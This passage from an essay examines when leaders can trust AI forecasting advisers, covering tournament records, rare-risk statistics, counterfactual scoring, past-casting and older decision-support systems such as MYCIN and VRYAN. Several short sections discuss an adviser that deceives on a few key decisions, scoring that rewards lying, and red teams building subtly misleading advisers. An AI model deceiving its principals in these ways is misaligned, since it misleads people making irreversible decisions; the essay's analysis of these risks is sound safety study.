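| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Up to about four months | A team of ten Pros | 0.26 points behind, not significant |
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Up to four months | Members of the public, including strong forecasters | First, second and fifth places |

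A statistical tie doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. The summer FutureEval figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be noticeably better or worse than the Pros. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a 2026 post on the blog *Telling the Future* by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls recent tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict contests.

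Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects more strongly to the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, although research has found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for the time since then, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is fair. The FutureEval results are better evidence for parity because those Pros worked together on the same questions at the same time.

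Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined the records of all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that none had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown.

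Matching a market is still useful, since its price combines what many people know. But nobody can bet on a secret missile programme, so the head of government's adviser would have no price to copy. He would learn most from its scores on questions where it had no market or published forecast to consult.

### How many cases it takes to check a small risk

Suppose the adviser says that the missile network has a 1% chance of starting an accidental war in its first year, when the real risk is 3%. A peaceful year would tell the head of government almost nothing about which figure was right, because peace was very likely either way. He would need to see what happened in many comparable cases. A normal approximation gives the number as

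n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the risk the adviser states and p₁ is the real risk. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate adviser, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching one that has understated the risk this much.

| Adviser says | Real risk | Comparable cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 20 |
| 1% | 3% | About 240 |
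| 0.1% | 0.3% | About 2,400 |

An exact calculation for the middle row gives about 260 cases. If the head of government cautiously assumes a 3% risk and wants equally strong evidence that it is only 1%, he needs about 330 cases. All these figures assume that the cases are independent.

There is no series of scored cases for catastrophic decisions. The nearest thing is the eighty or so years without a nuclear war since the Second World War. The chance of eighty such years in a row is about 45% if the annual risk is 1%, and about 9% if it is 3%. This favours the lower figure by about five to one, which is useful but far from conclusive. Two automated missile networks also never faced each other in those years, so the record may be a poor guide to that situation.

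Tournament scores can't reliably reveal small errors in the probabilities an adviser gives for rare events. An adviser that says 1% about events that happen 3% of the time adds only 0.0004 to its expected Brier score. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, which penalizes such errors more heavily, it loses about 1.3 points per question on average. That is well within the margin of error for a whole season, even if the adviser makes this mistake on every question.

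A defence ministry could easily test the same adviser on ordinary events that are unlikely to happen. It could ask thousands of questions about unlikely bankruptcies, resignations and power cuts in the next three months, pick out the events the adviser gave about a 1% chance, and count how many happened. This would test whether such events happen about 1% of the time. The head of government would still have to judge whether an adviser that gives reliable estimates for bankruptcies also does so for accidental war.

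### Why a record may not carry over

The habits that earn good scores on ordinary questions can fail when something unprecedented happens. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, but an adviser that expected little to change would have an excellent record until a war began.

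Forecasts of AI progress may already show this weakness. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for present circumstances. Alexander suggests that in AI, this method may do worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as that models improve predictably when trained with more computing power.

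Others reply that AI abilities tend to improve together, so the misses may amount to one large error rather than many separate ones. If so, forecasters might do better from now on, but anyone's record would also contain fewer independent cases. A hundred forecasts that all depend on how fast AI improves may give the principal little more evidence than one would about whether to trust the next.

There is no easy way to correct for this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that if a forecasting system is told to assume very fast AI progress, it raises its estimates for every question about AI without really working out what would follow.

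A principal cannot check long-range forecasts in time. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a commercial forecasting system whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. In about five minutes it gave a 7% chance, sensibly citing the number of viruses and the difficulty of getting people to use a nasal spray regularly. But nobody can score the answer for years, and the system will be long obsolete by 2040.

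Even a tournament about existential risk has mostly produced scores for short-range forecasts. In 2022, its 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. These scores therefore give little reason to prefer either group when they disagree about the distant future.

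Developers also keep changing their systems. Entrants in FutureEval may switch to a newer model or rewrite their instructions during a season, so the record under one bot's name can come from several different forecasters. A company might likewise sell a head of government an adviser with a five-year record even though its current model had been in use for only a few weeks.

Luck and selection can make an adviser look more skilled than it is. If all 274 bots in the summer tournament were equally skilled, about 14 would still beat the average by a margin that looks significant at the 5% level. A vendor could also run many versions privately and advertise the best. Buyers can guard against this by testing the chosen version on new questions, as Metaculus does when it picks its bot team.

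Ordinary scores would not expose an adviser built to deceive its user about only a few decisions, because it would forecast honestly on everything else.

### Options that nobody chose

Advice usually compares several options, but people see the outcome of only the one they choose. When the head of government dropped the missile network after his adviser's warning, he gave up the chance to find out whether the warning was right. If an adviser's warnings always persuaded people, none of those warnings would ever be scored.

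Scoring an adviser only on the chosen option can also reward lies. Suppose the head of government wants his rival to withdraw some missiles within a year. Offering talks has a 60% chance of working, and imposing sanctions has a 10% chance. He picks whichever option his adviser rates higher, then scores the adviser only on its forecast for that option.

If the adviser is honest, the leader offers talks, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it claims that talks have only a 5% chance of success, he imposes sanctions instead. It honestly gives these a 10% chance, so its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so lying gives the adviser a much better score but leaves the leader with a much worse policy. Training an AI system on such scores could favour forecasts that push leaders towards options with predictable results, even if the system never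 planned this.

This problem is well known in the theory of decision markets, which are prediction markets that help people choose between options. The solution is to choose at random some of the time. In the example, the head of government could take the option his adviser rates higher with 90% probability and the other with 10% probability. He would then divide the adviser's score by the probability of the option he took, so a score from the less likely option counts nine times as much.

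On average, the adviser's score now fully reflects its errors about both options. Its expected score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 if it is honest, and about 0.63 if it tells the same lie about talks. To reward honest forecasts about every option, a leader has to give each option some chance of being chosen, because a false forecast about an option he is certain to reject can never worsen the adviser's score.

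He could instead reward the adviser according to how well his policy turned out. This would encourage it to recommend the best option, but it could still exaggerate how bad the others were, and he might need an accurate assessment of them if circumstances changed.

Random choice is practical for small decisions that a government makes many times and can reverse. Brazil, for example, used a lottery to decide which municipalities to audit. But no responsible leader would activate a missile network by lottery to improve an adviser's record. Lowering the chance of the worse option to 1% wouldn't help much, because each time that option was chosen, its score would have to be counted a hundred times, and the record could then depend on one or two unusual cases.

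Randomness also helps with a less obvious problem. Alexander points out that a forecast can correctly predict what will follow a choice even if the choice doesn't cause it. For example, a bad economy might help one party win an election and then continue after it takes office. A forecaster could correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if that party wins, without showing that the party would harm the economy. Similarly, states may automate their missiles because they already expect a war. Wars would then be more common among states with automated missiles even if automation did nothing to cause them.

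An AI forecaster can try to separate cause from circumstance by making a forecast for each combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team, but AI can handle them fairly easily. At least one company already does something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test that AI systems were significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than at ordinary ones.

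The institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like to see how the outcome changes. This could show whether an adviser can tell a cause from a coincidence. But Freeciv has fixed rules, and real governments can do things that no game designer thought of.

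### Testing long forecasts on shorter ones and on the past

Finnveden proposed several ways round these limits in his essay for Forethought. He expects forecasters to learn differently at different horizons:

- **Days.** AI can write questions about tomorrow's news, forecast the answers and score itself after reading the next day's paper. This would supply enough data for a model to learn intuitions that nobody could put into words.
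- **One to twelve months.** There is less data, but researchers can tell different systems to use different strategies, check that they really use them and see which strategies work best. They can then teach the best ones to other models.
- **More than a year.** Outcomes come too late to train on, so developers have to rely on people's judgments of the forecasts.

Finnveden would use forecasts in the middle range to learn how to judge those in the longest. Researchers could test, for example, whether arguments from analogy tend to produce accurate six-month forecasts, and use the answer when judging a ten-year forecast. He wants people to be able to understand the lessons. A general finding about analogies might still hold at a longer horizon, but if nobody knew why a successful 100,000-word instruction worked, people couldn't tell whether it would keep working.

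The laboratory's results would be most convincing if the same strategies were best at one month, three months and twelve months, because that would be some evidence that which strategies work best doesn't depend on the horizon. If the ranking of strategies kept changing as the horizon grew, researchers would have little reason to trust it at ten years.

Past-casting is a more direct test, in which researchers ask a system to forecast events that have already happened, without showing it anything from after the forecast date. They can score the forecasts immediately, which helps when a developer has just replaced the model. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a recent version in which AI systems search an archive and the live web but see only material published before the forecast date. Every model did worse than the market without searching. Searching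 improved every model's forecasts and made the leading models as accurate as market prices.

A model can still reproduce an answer from its training data. The benchmark deals with this by generating new questions about events that occur after the model's training data ends. That works for recent events but doesn't show how well a system forecasts decades ahead.

Finnveden wants someone to train a capable model without any data from the last three years, or perhaps the last 30 or even 300. Researchers could ask a model trained only on data through 1996 to predict the next thirty years, then immediately check which of its methods worked.

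Keeping later information out of a test on past events is hard, because researchers have to work out when enormous amounts of text were written, and websites often revise old articles in ways that reveal later events. Halawi and colleagues avoided the problem by letting their system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Researchers could also check whether a page appears in an old copy of the internet, or have an AI estimate its age. Mistaking a new page for an old one could give away the answer, while the opposite error does little harm because the model only loses some information.

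Developers could also train a model on text in chronological order and save copies along the way, producing forecasters that each know history up to a different year. They would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, and nobody yet knows whether it would make the final model worse, so Finnveden wants small trials soon. Little text survives from 300 years ago, so modern AI would have to write most of the training material for a model limited to knowledge from that time, and might let modern knowledge slip in.

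Past-casting can supply many more long-range questions, but they all come from one history. A forecaster that failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union would get hundreds of later questions wrong for the same reason. No nuclear war has broken out since 1945, so every question about whether one would has the same answer. Training on these questions would reward a model for treating every warning of nuclear war as a false alarm, even in crises that ended well only by luck.

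Finnveden also wants red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team would make some advisers as subtly misleading as it could, alongside experiments that make advisers as accurate as possible. Researchers would then see whether people using the misleading advisers noticed or ended up with terrible forecasts. If the questions resolved in a few months, researchers could measure how much damage the bad advice did.

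If the red team fooled people, Finnveden would assume that a scheming AI could mislead its users about medium-range and long-range questions. He thinks it could probably also mislead them about short-range questions, in rare situations that it recognised as important. The persuasion experiments in which people hardly noticed false claims suggest that a red team would often succeed. If it failed, that would be reassuring, but a more capable system might find a trick the red team had missed.

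Past-casting tests whether an adviser can predict events far in advance, and red teams test whether its users would notice if it stopped telling them the truth. Neither method shows what would have happened if people had decided differently.

### What a good record entitles a principal to believe

A leader can reasonably rely on an AI adviser's track record for questions similar in subject and time horizon to those it has been scored on, provided the leader uses the version that earned the score. Someone other than the vendor should choose the scored questions. Good Judgment suggests taking them from real decision-makers, which has become affordable. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

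The head of government could therefore break his decision into parts and find out which ones the record covers. Engineers can check the adviser's estimates of how often sensors fail within a year. His ministry can score hundreds of its forecasts about how the rival reacts to exercises, speeches and new deployments over the next three months. If the adviser did well on both, he should probably trust it more than his own impressions on those points. But the record doesn't cover its estimate of how two automated networks would behave together for twenty years, so he needs an argument for that estimate that his staff can examine.

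A public record could help an AI adviser's user and his rival accept the same forecast, which is useful if they want to negotiate. The user should keep scoring the adviser after he adopts it, because a good record can contribute to trust lock-in if nobody updates it.

A track record can support an AI adviser's warnings better than its reassurances. If the adviser often assigns events a 10% chance, a hundred resolved forecasts at that level will show roughly whether such events happen 10% of the time. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe below 0.1%, confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 comparable cases without a catastrophe.

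This difference affects what he should do. Suppose that delaying the network would do 1% as much harm as an accidental war and would remove the risk of one, so that delay is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%. If the adviser estimates the risk at 10%, he should delay even if the true risk is only a fifth of that. If it estimates 0.5% and the true risk is five times that, going ahead would be a serious mistake, and the adviser's record on ordinary questions probably wouldn't reveal the error. He can often act on a well-scored adviser's warning because of its record alone, at least if caution does little harm, but if it reassures him about something irreversible, he should also ask for reasons he can check and keep a way to stop.

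## What earlier decision-support and expert systems did for leaders

A leader may have good reason to trust an AI adviser and still never consult it, or consult it and end up no better off. Earlier systems give some idea of how often this happens. Since the 1970s, doctors, executives and governments have used decision support systems, software that gathers, models or displays information for a person who must decide. Some were expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to reach conclusions. The evidence on political leaders is limited to case histories. The best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals can compare thousands of patients whose doctors had a system's advice with thousands whose doctors did not.

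### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules, each of which linked a few observations to a conclusion. One said roughly that if an organism is round, grows in chains and turns purple under a standard stain, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, the program combined them as

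x + y(1 − x)

so evidence of 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

MYCIN worked backwards from the decision. The choice of drug depended on the likely organisms, so the program looked for rules that could identify them, and then for the facts those rules required. If it couldn't infer a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. The doctor could ask why the fact was needed, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

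*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside experts then judged these prescriptions and the treatment each patient actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that some of the prescriptions came from a computer.

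| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most experts accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest rating, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. The trial shows that it was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was reliably better. It also recommended fewer drugs than the patients' own doctors, who gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

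The experts rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions and 37.5% of the best specialist's, largely because they disagreed with one another. In one case, most agreed with MYCIN that the patient needed drugs for tuberculosis, but two called that treatment unacceptable. Yu and colleagues suggest that blind judging could help assess other programs whose advice has no clear right answer. It could help test an AI policy adviser, where reputation and party loyalty would otherwise influence the judges, but it measures only whether experts approve of the advice.

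MYCIN never entered routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that it ran only in a research setting and that clinical use would have to wait for more evaluation. The 1979 trial provided some of that evaluation, but it did not settle whether doctors would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost or who would be legally responsible.

MYCIN was also inconvenient to use. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, opens by explaining which keys delete a letter, a word or a line. The doctor then had to type in answers about the patient one at a time because the program had no connection to the hospital's records, and this could take half an hour. Asking a specialist down the corridor was quicker. So an advisory system can match the best people in its field and still change almost nothing because it takes too long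 to use.

### Better practice, much the same outcomes

Later systems were part of the software doctors already used, and many changed what doctors did. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials, counting a trial as a success if at least half of its measured outcomes improved significantly. Doctors' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64%), but patients' outcomes improved in only 7 of the 52 that measured them (13%).

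Simple reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccination, worked in 16 of 21 trials, while systems meant to help with diagnosis worked in 4 of 10. Systems that prompted doctors automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that doctors had to start themselves.

Trials succeeded 74% of the time when a system's own developers ran them and 28% of the time when other people did. Developers may be better at installing their own systems, or more inclined to find that the systems work. Either way, a government should expect an AI adviser to perform worse than it did in its supplier's studies.

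The small size of the trials could partly explain the lack of benefit to patients. Only nine of the 100 reported choosing their sample size to detect a change in a patient outcome. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) used much more data, combining 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, the share of patients who reached a target such as healthy blood pressure rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

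These two figures come from different sets of trials, but they would be consistent if about one in twenty changes in care brought a patient to the target. That is plausible, since recommended treatments often don't help a given patient and some of the changes affected only paperwork. In an accompanying editorial, Sarkar called the systems' current performance disappointing and argued for a change of direction.

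In the most successful quarter of trials, the systems improved care by 10 to 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues could not explain why these systems did better, though gains were larger in children's medicine and where few patients had already been getting the right care. Systems that made doctors record a reason for rejecting the advice did 4.8 percentage points better, but the difference was barely statistically significant. A cabinet could easily copy this rule by making ministers record why they overruled a warning.

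Many doctors don't use the systems. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) examined this as a possible reason for the weak results. Doctors used the systems 34% of the time on average, and only about one in eight eligible studies reported use at all, according to the findings quoted in Healthcare Economist's *How often do clinicians use computerized clinical decision support systems?*

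Doctors are fairly easy to help with this sort of advice. They want their patients to recover, they can usually act on a recommendation within minutes, and researchers have tested many of the recommendations in trials. A head of government often has to persuade a legislature and a civil service before acting on advice, and that advice may not be based on any experiments. Good advice therefore probably loses more of its effect in politics than in medicine before it changes outcomes.

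### Executive information systems and Cybersyn

The first computer systems for leaders mostly displayed information. In the 1980s large companies installed executive information systems, which put sales, costs and production figures on a screen in the chief executive's office and could break down any total by factory or region. John Rockart and Michael Treacy drew attention to the early ones in their 1982 article "The CEO Goes On-Line". One of the best known, at the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia, had a small staff who checked the figures and added comments.

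The evidence that these systems improved decisions is thin. In a survey by Dorothy Leidner and Joyce Elam in the early 1990s, executives who had used their systems more often and for longer reported that they spotted problems sooner and decided faster. But these were the executives' own impressions, and those who found a system useless had presumably stopped using it. Faster decisions may also be worse. The systems could show a chief executive that sales had fallen in one region, but the executive still had to work out why and what to do.

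Chile had tried something more ambitious a decade earlier. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over much of the country's industry and had few people who knew how to run it, so it invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system to help, later known as Cybersyn. Eden Medina tells its history in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

Factories sent production figures by telex, a network of connected typewriters, to a computer in Santiago. Software compared each figure with its recent trend. If a change was too large to be ordinary variation, the software alerted the factory's own managers first, giving them time to solve the problem before it went to the next level up. Beer wanted to inform the centre without letting it interfere in everything. The plan also included an economic simulator for testing policies and an operations room where seven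 people could call up charts with buttons in their armrests.

The telex network was the simplest part of Chile's Project Cybersyn and the most useful. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. This helped the government keep supplies moving, but it didn't settle the dispute, which ended after President Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

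The software never became a regular part of economic policy, and the operations room remained a prototype. The project ended when the armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, so nobody can say how well a finished version would have worked. But the main danger to Chile's government came from opponents who wanted it gone, and better production figures could do little to change that.

### VRYAN

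In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model called VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It was built for the kind of decision that matters most here, and it may have made nuclear war more likely. Most of what is public about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret American review that has since been partly declassified. The review drew heavily on defectors and other intelligence sources, so the details are less certain than those of a published system.

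According to the review, VRYAN held 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, including the state budget, the labour pool and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly chose the factors that had seemed decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data up to date. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it:

- 70 would give a comfortable margin.
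- 60 would be enough to make the country safe from a first strike.
- 45 was its score by 1984.
- Below 40 it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee its security.

Reports based on the model reportedly went to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, once a month.

The model compared the strength of two countries, which is weak evidence of whether either intends to attack. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might be inclined to strike once it had decisive superiority. No data entered into VRYAN could have shown this assumption to be false. A relative score can also fall for harmless reasons. If American strength grew by a third, largely through economic growth, while Soviet strength stayed the same, a Soviet score of 60 would drop to 45 without any American preparation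 for war.

VRYAN was a problem because it did what its principals wanted. It gave them a precise, regularly updated number when they already suspected the answer. The board thought such a number would have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. VRYAN was particularly dangerous because Soviet military doctrine held that whoever launched a massed nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage.

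The board's review says that reliance on the VRYAN model was probably a major influence on how Soviet leaders saw the danger, but that its effect on the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". The board found no evidence that the Politburo had tied contingency plans to the model's score. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, such as new American missiles in Europe that they believed could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The CIA (1997) also judged that the fear was largely genuine, though historians still disagree about the episode (Wilson Center, *Forecasting Nuclear War*).

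The human analysts who advised American leaders did not do well either. In 1984 they told the president that they strongly believed Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this was far too confident given how little anyone knew about Soviet decision-making. It wanted analysts to set out a few possible explanations, estimate the probability of each, and assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it.

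Suppose the Soviet alarm was 80% likely to be propaganda and 20% likely to be real, and that dismissing a real fear would be fifty times as harmful as taking propaganda seriously. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 50 = 10 for dismissing the alarm and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for taking it seriously, so a president should act cautiously even though the fear is probably not real. An AI adviser could also present the probabilities and the harm from each possible mistake, which would be more useful to a leader than only the most likely answer.

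Luck was part of what helped in 1983. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, noticed and recommended that US forces not raise their own alert level. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that he made the right decision, though he lacked the information that would have justified it.

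### The seabed-mining model

In the late 1970s a computer model helped governments with opposed interests agree on terms for mining manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. The governments were negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea, and a new International Seabed Authority was to represent humankind as the owner of the nodules. As Pal explains in *Financial Arrangements*, one negotiating group had to settle what mining companies or states would pay the Authority. Developing countries wanted high payments, and the countries whose companies had the technology wanted low ones. Nobody had ever run such a mine, so nobody knew how much a miner could afford to pay.

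A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a model of the engineering and economics of a mine. Negotiators could enter a combination of fees, royalties and profit shares and see what it would leave for the company and the Authority. *Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury, describes how the model led both India and the United States to change their positions. India had proposed that a company pay $60 million for each site at the start, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that paying so much five years before the mine earned anything would make mining almost impossible. It also showed that a mine could afford some initial fee, which American negotiators had not learned from the mining companies.

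The timing of the payment explains much of this. If a company needs a 15% annual return on its money, $60 million paid five years early costs it as much as

$60 million × 1.15⁵ ≈ $121 million

paid when revenue begins. The Authority could therefore collect a good deal more by waiting, at the same cost to the company. A bargain of this kind makes both sides better off, but neither is likely to find it while they argue only about whether $60 million is fair.

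The rivals accepted the model for several reasons. MIT was not a party to the talks, and its results were awkward for both sides. Delegates could question the modellers, including at informal meetings that Quaker and Methodist groups arranged, and could test their own proposals without committing themselves. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group, reported that the group's financial experts could not have continued without first agreeing on a set of assumptions. Agreeing on them narrowed the argument to questions such as the future price of nickel, on which people can compare evidence.

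The model also helped people save face. In *The computer as mediator*, James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation, studied four negotiations that used models. He found that when a model appears independent and credible, a negotiator who doesn't want to concede to an opponent can say instead that an analysis convinced him. Leaders often need such an excuse, and a private adviser's forecast doesn't provide one.

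J. D. Nyhart, who led the MIT work, thought well of it. *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that rivals gain most from building a model together, because this exposes unrealistic private assumptions and gets people talking about how things work instead of defending positions.

Sebenius also warned that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash, as soon happened with the treaty. The experts had found payment terms that both sides could accept, but the new American government objected to the whole arrangement. According to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign because of the seabed-mining regime, and most other industrialised states signed but held back from ratifying. An agreement in 1994 removed most of the obstacles,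 partly by dropping the detailed payment terms that the model had helped to produce.

The method kept its reputation, though. The Authority later hired MIT again, and the MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares ways for mining contractors to pay the Authority.

### RAINS and the sulphur protocol

A shared model had more lasting results in a treaty on acid rain. Sulphur from power stations drifts across borders and damages lakes and forests, as emissions from British coal did in Norway. In 1985 many European countries agreed that each would cut its sulphur emissions, or their flow across borders, by 30%. The equal percentage was simple, but it ignored where the sulphur landed and how much a cut would cost.

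For the next agreement, signed in Oslo in 1994, negotiators used RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. It combined each country's emissions, the share of them that fell on each part of Europe, the amount of acid each area could absorb without damage, and the cost of cleaning up. If eᵢ is country i's emissions and tᵢⱼ is the share that lands in area j, the sulphur falling there is

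dⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢⱼ eᵢ + background

RAINS could search for the cheapest set of national cuts that kept every dⱼ within a chosen limit.

The savings from this can be large. Suppose that two countries, A and B, each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur, and that 30% of A's and 10% of B's falls on the same forest, which therefore receives 40,000 tonnes. The goal is to reduce that to 25,000 tonnes. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs $1,000 in A and $3,000 in B. If both countries cut their emissions by 37.5%, they would reach the goal for $150 million. If A alone cut its emissions by half, it would reach the goal for $50 million.

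But country A might reasonably ask why it should pay for everything. Governments could use the model to see what a fair-sounding rule would cost, but not to settle who owed what to whom. They chose a target that would close 60% of the gap between existing pollution and what nature could absorb, and used the model's results as the starting point for bargaining. Some then promised smaller cuts than those in the results.

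Both sides of the Cold War contributed to the model's sources. They had created the institute jointly. The estimates of how sulphur travelled came from a European monitoring programme with centres in Oslo and Moscow, and countries helped to map how much acid their own soils and lakes could take. A government that disliked a result could look for the figure behind it and dispute that. The negotiators also used the model for years, so they came to know its strengths and faults before much depended on it.

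It is hard to say how much of the fall in European sulphur pollution RAINS caused, because countries were also switching from coal to gas and industry in the former communist states had collapsed. The model probably did more to shape the agreement than to make governments want one.

### AI advisers in government since 2025

Some governments have given AI a formal advisory role. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Its stated purposes include analysing decisions as ministers make them and giving technical advice. The government does not appear to have published any of the system's advice, or an account of a decision that the advice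 changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the system has helped.

Albania went further in name when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella in September 2025 as a minister responsible for public procurement. He said it would make tenders free of corruption. This is closer to handing over decisions than to taking advice, but the title doesn't show much about what officials let the system decide.

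Informal use may be more important. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often asked AI chatbots for a second opinion. Critics objected that he was relying on a foreign company's product. A leader can consult a chatbot in a minute, without a procurement process, and nobody needs to keep a record of what the leader asked or whether the answer influenced them.

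Britain has published more evidence, though about officials rather than ministers. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants, users of Microsoft's AI assistant estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that staff liked the assistant, but it found no robust evidence that the time saved made them more productive. This resembles the medical results, in which changes in how people worked were much easier to find than changes in what they achieved.

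### Conditions for useful advice, and what language models change

The systems that helped most answered a limited question at the moment someone had to decide. A reminder to vaccinate appears while the patient is in the room, and the seabed model tested a fee while delegates were discussing it. The advice also served goals the users already had. Doctors wanted healthy patients, and the governments at Oslo wanted less acid rain for less money. In the two negotiations, people who distrusted one another could examine the model's assumptions, and they decided for themselves who deserved what. VRYAN, by contrast, was secret, its users could not question its central assumption, and only one side could see the result.

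These few cases can't prove the conditions are necessary, particularly since people are more likely to write about models that worked. But they give a government some idea of what to ask for.

Language models remove several obstacles to using earlier systems. MYCIN needed specialists to write its rules and a doctor to type in the facts, whereas a language model can read a patient's or a ministry's files. It can also discuss almost any subject and answer follow-up questions in ordinary language. Low use of earlier systems may therefore not predict how often leaders will consult new ones. The weak link between changed practice and better outcomes is more likely to persist, because it depends more on whether the recommended action works than on the software.

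A language model can also question its task, whereas VRYAN could only recalculate the balance of forces. A model that was a good adviser might have pointed out, from the same data, that American superiority in the late 1940s had not led to an attack, and asked what evidence would show that the KGB's assumption was wrong. The people it served might not have welcomed this. They could also have trained or instructed it to keep to the assumption, and it would then have produced arguments for their fear that were much more persuasive than VRYAN's score of 45.

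In other respects the older systems were easier to trust. When MYCIN explained why it was asking a question, it showed the rule it was using, whereas the reasons a language model gives may not be how it reached its answer. Two governments that ran RAINS with the same figures got the same result, but a language model may answer differently if someone rewords the question.

Rivals could each use their own language model to help build one shared model with explicit assumptions, search it for errors and explain the results to ministers. They would then need to trust only the shared model, which both sides could run and check. Building such a model took a team of specialists at MIT a long time, so most negotiations have gone without one. If AI makes such models easy to build, delegates could have one for a dispute over missiles or computing power within days, though they would still have to agree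 on what to put into it.

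## Whether these tools can be developed ahead of dangerous capabilities

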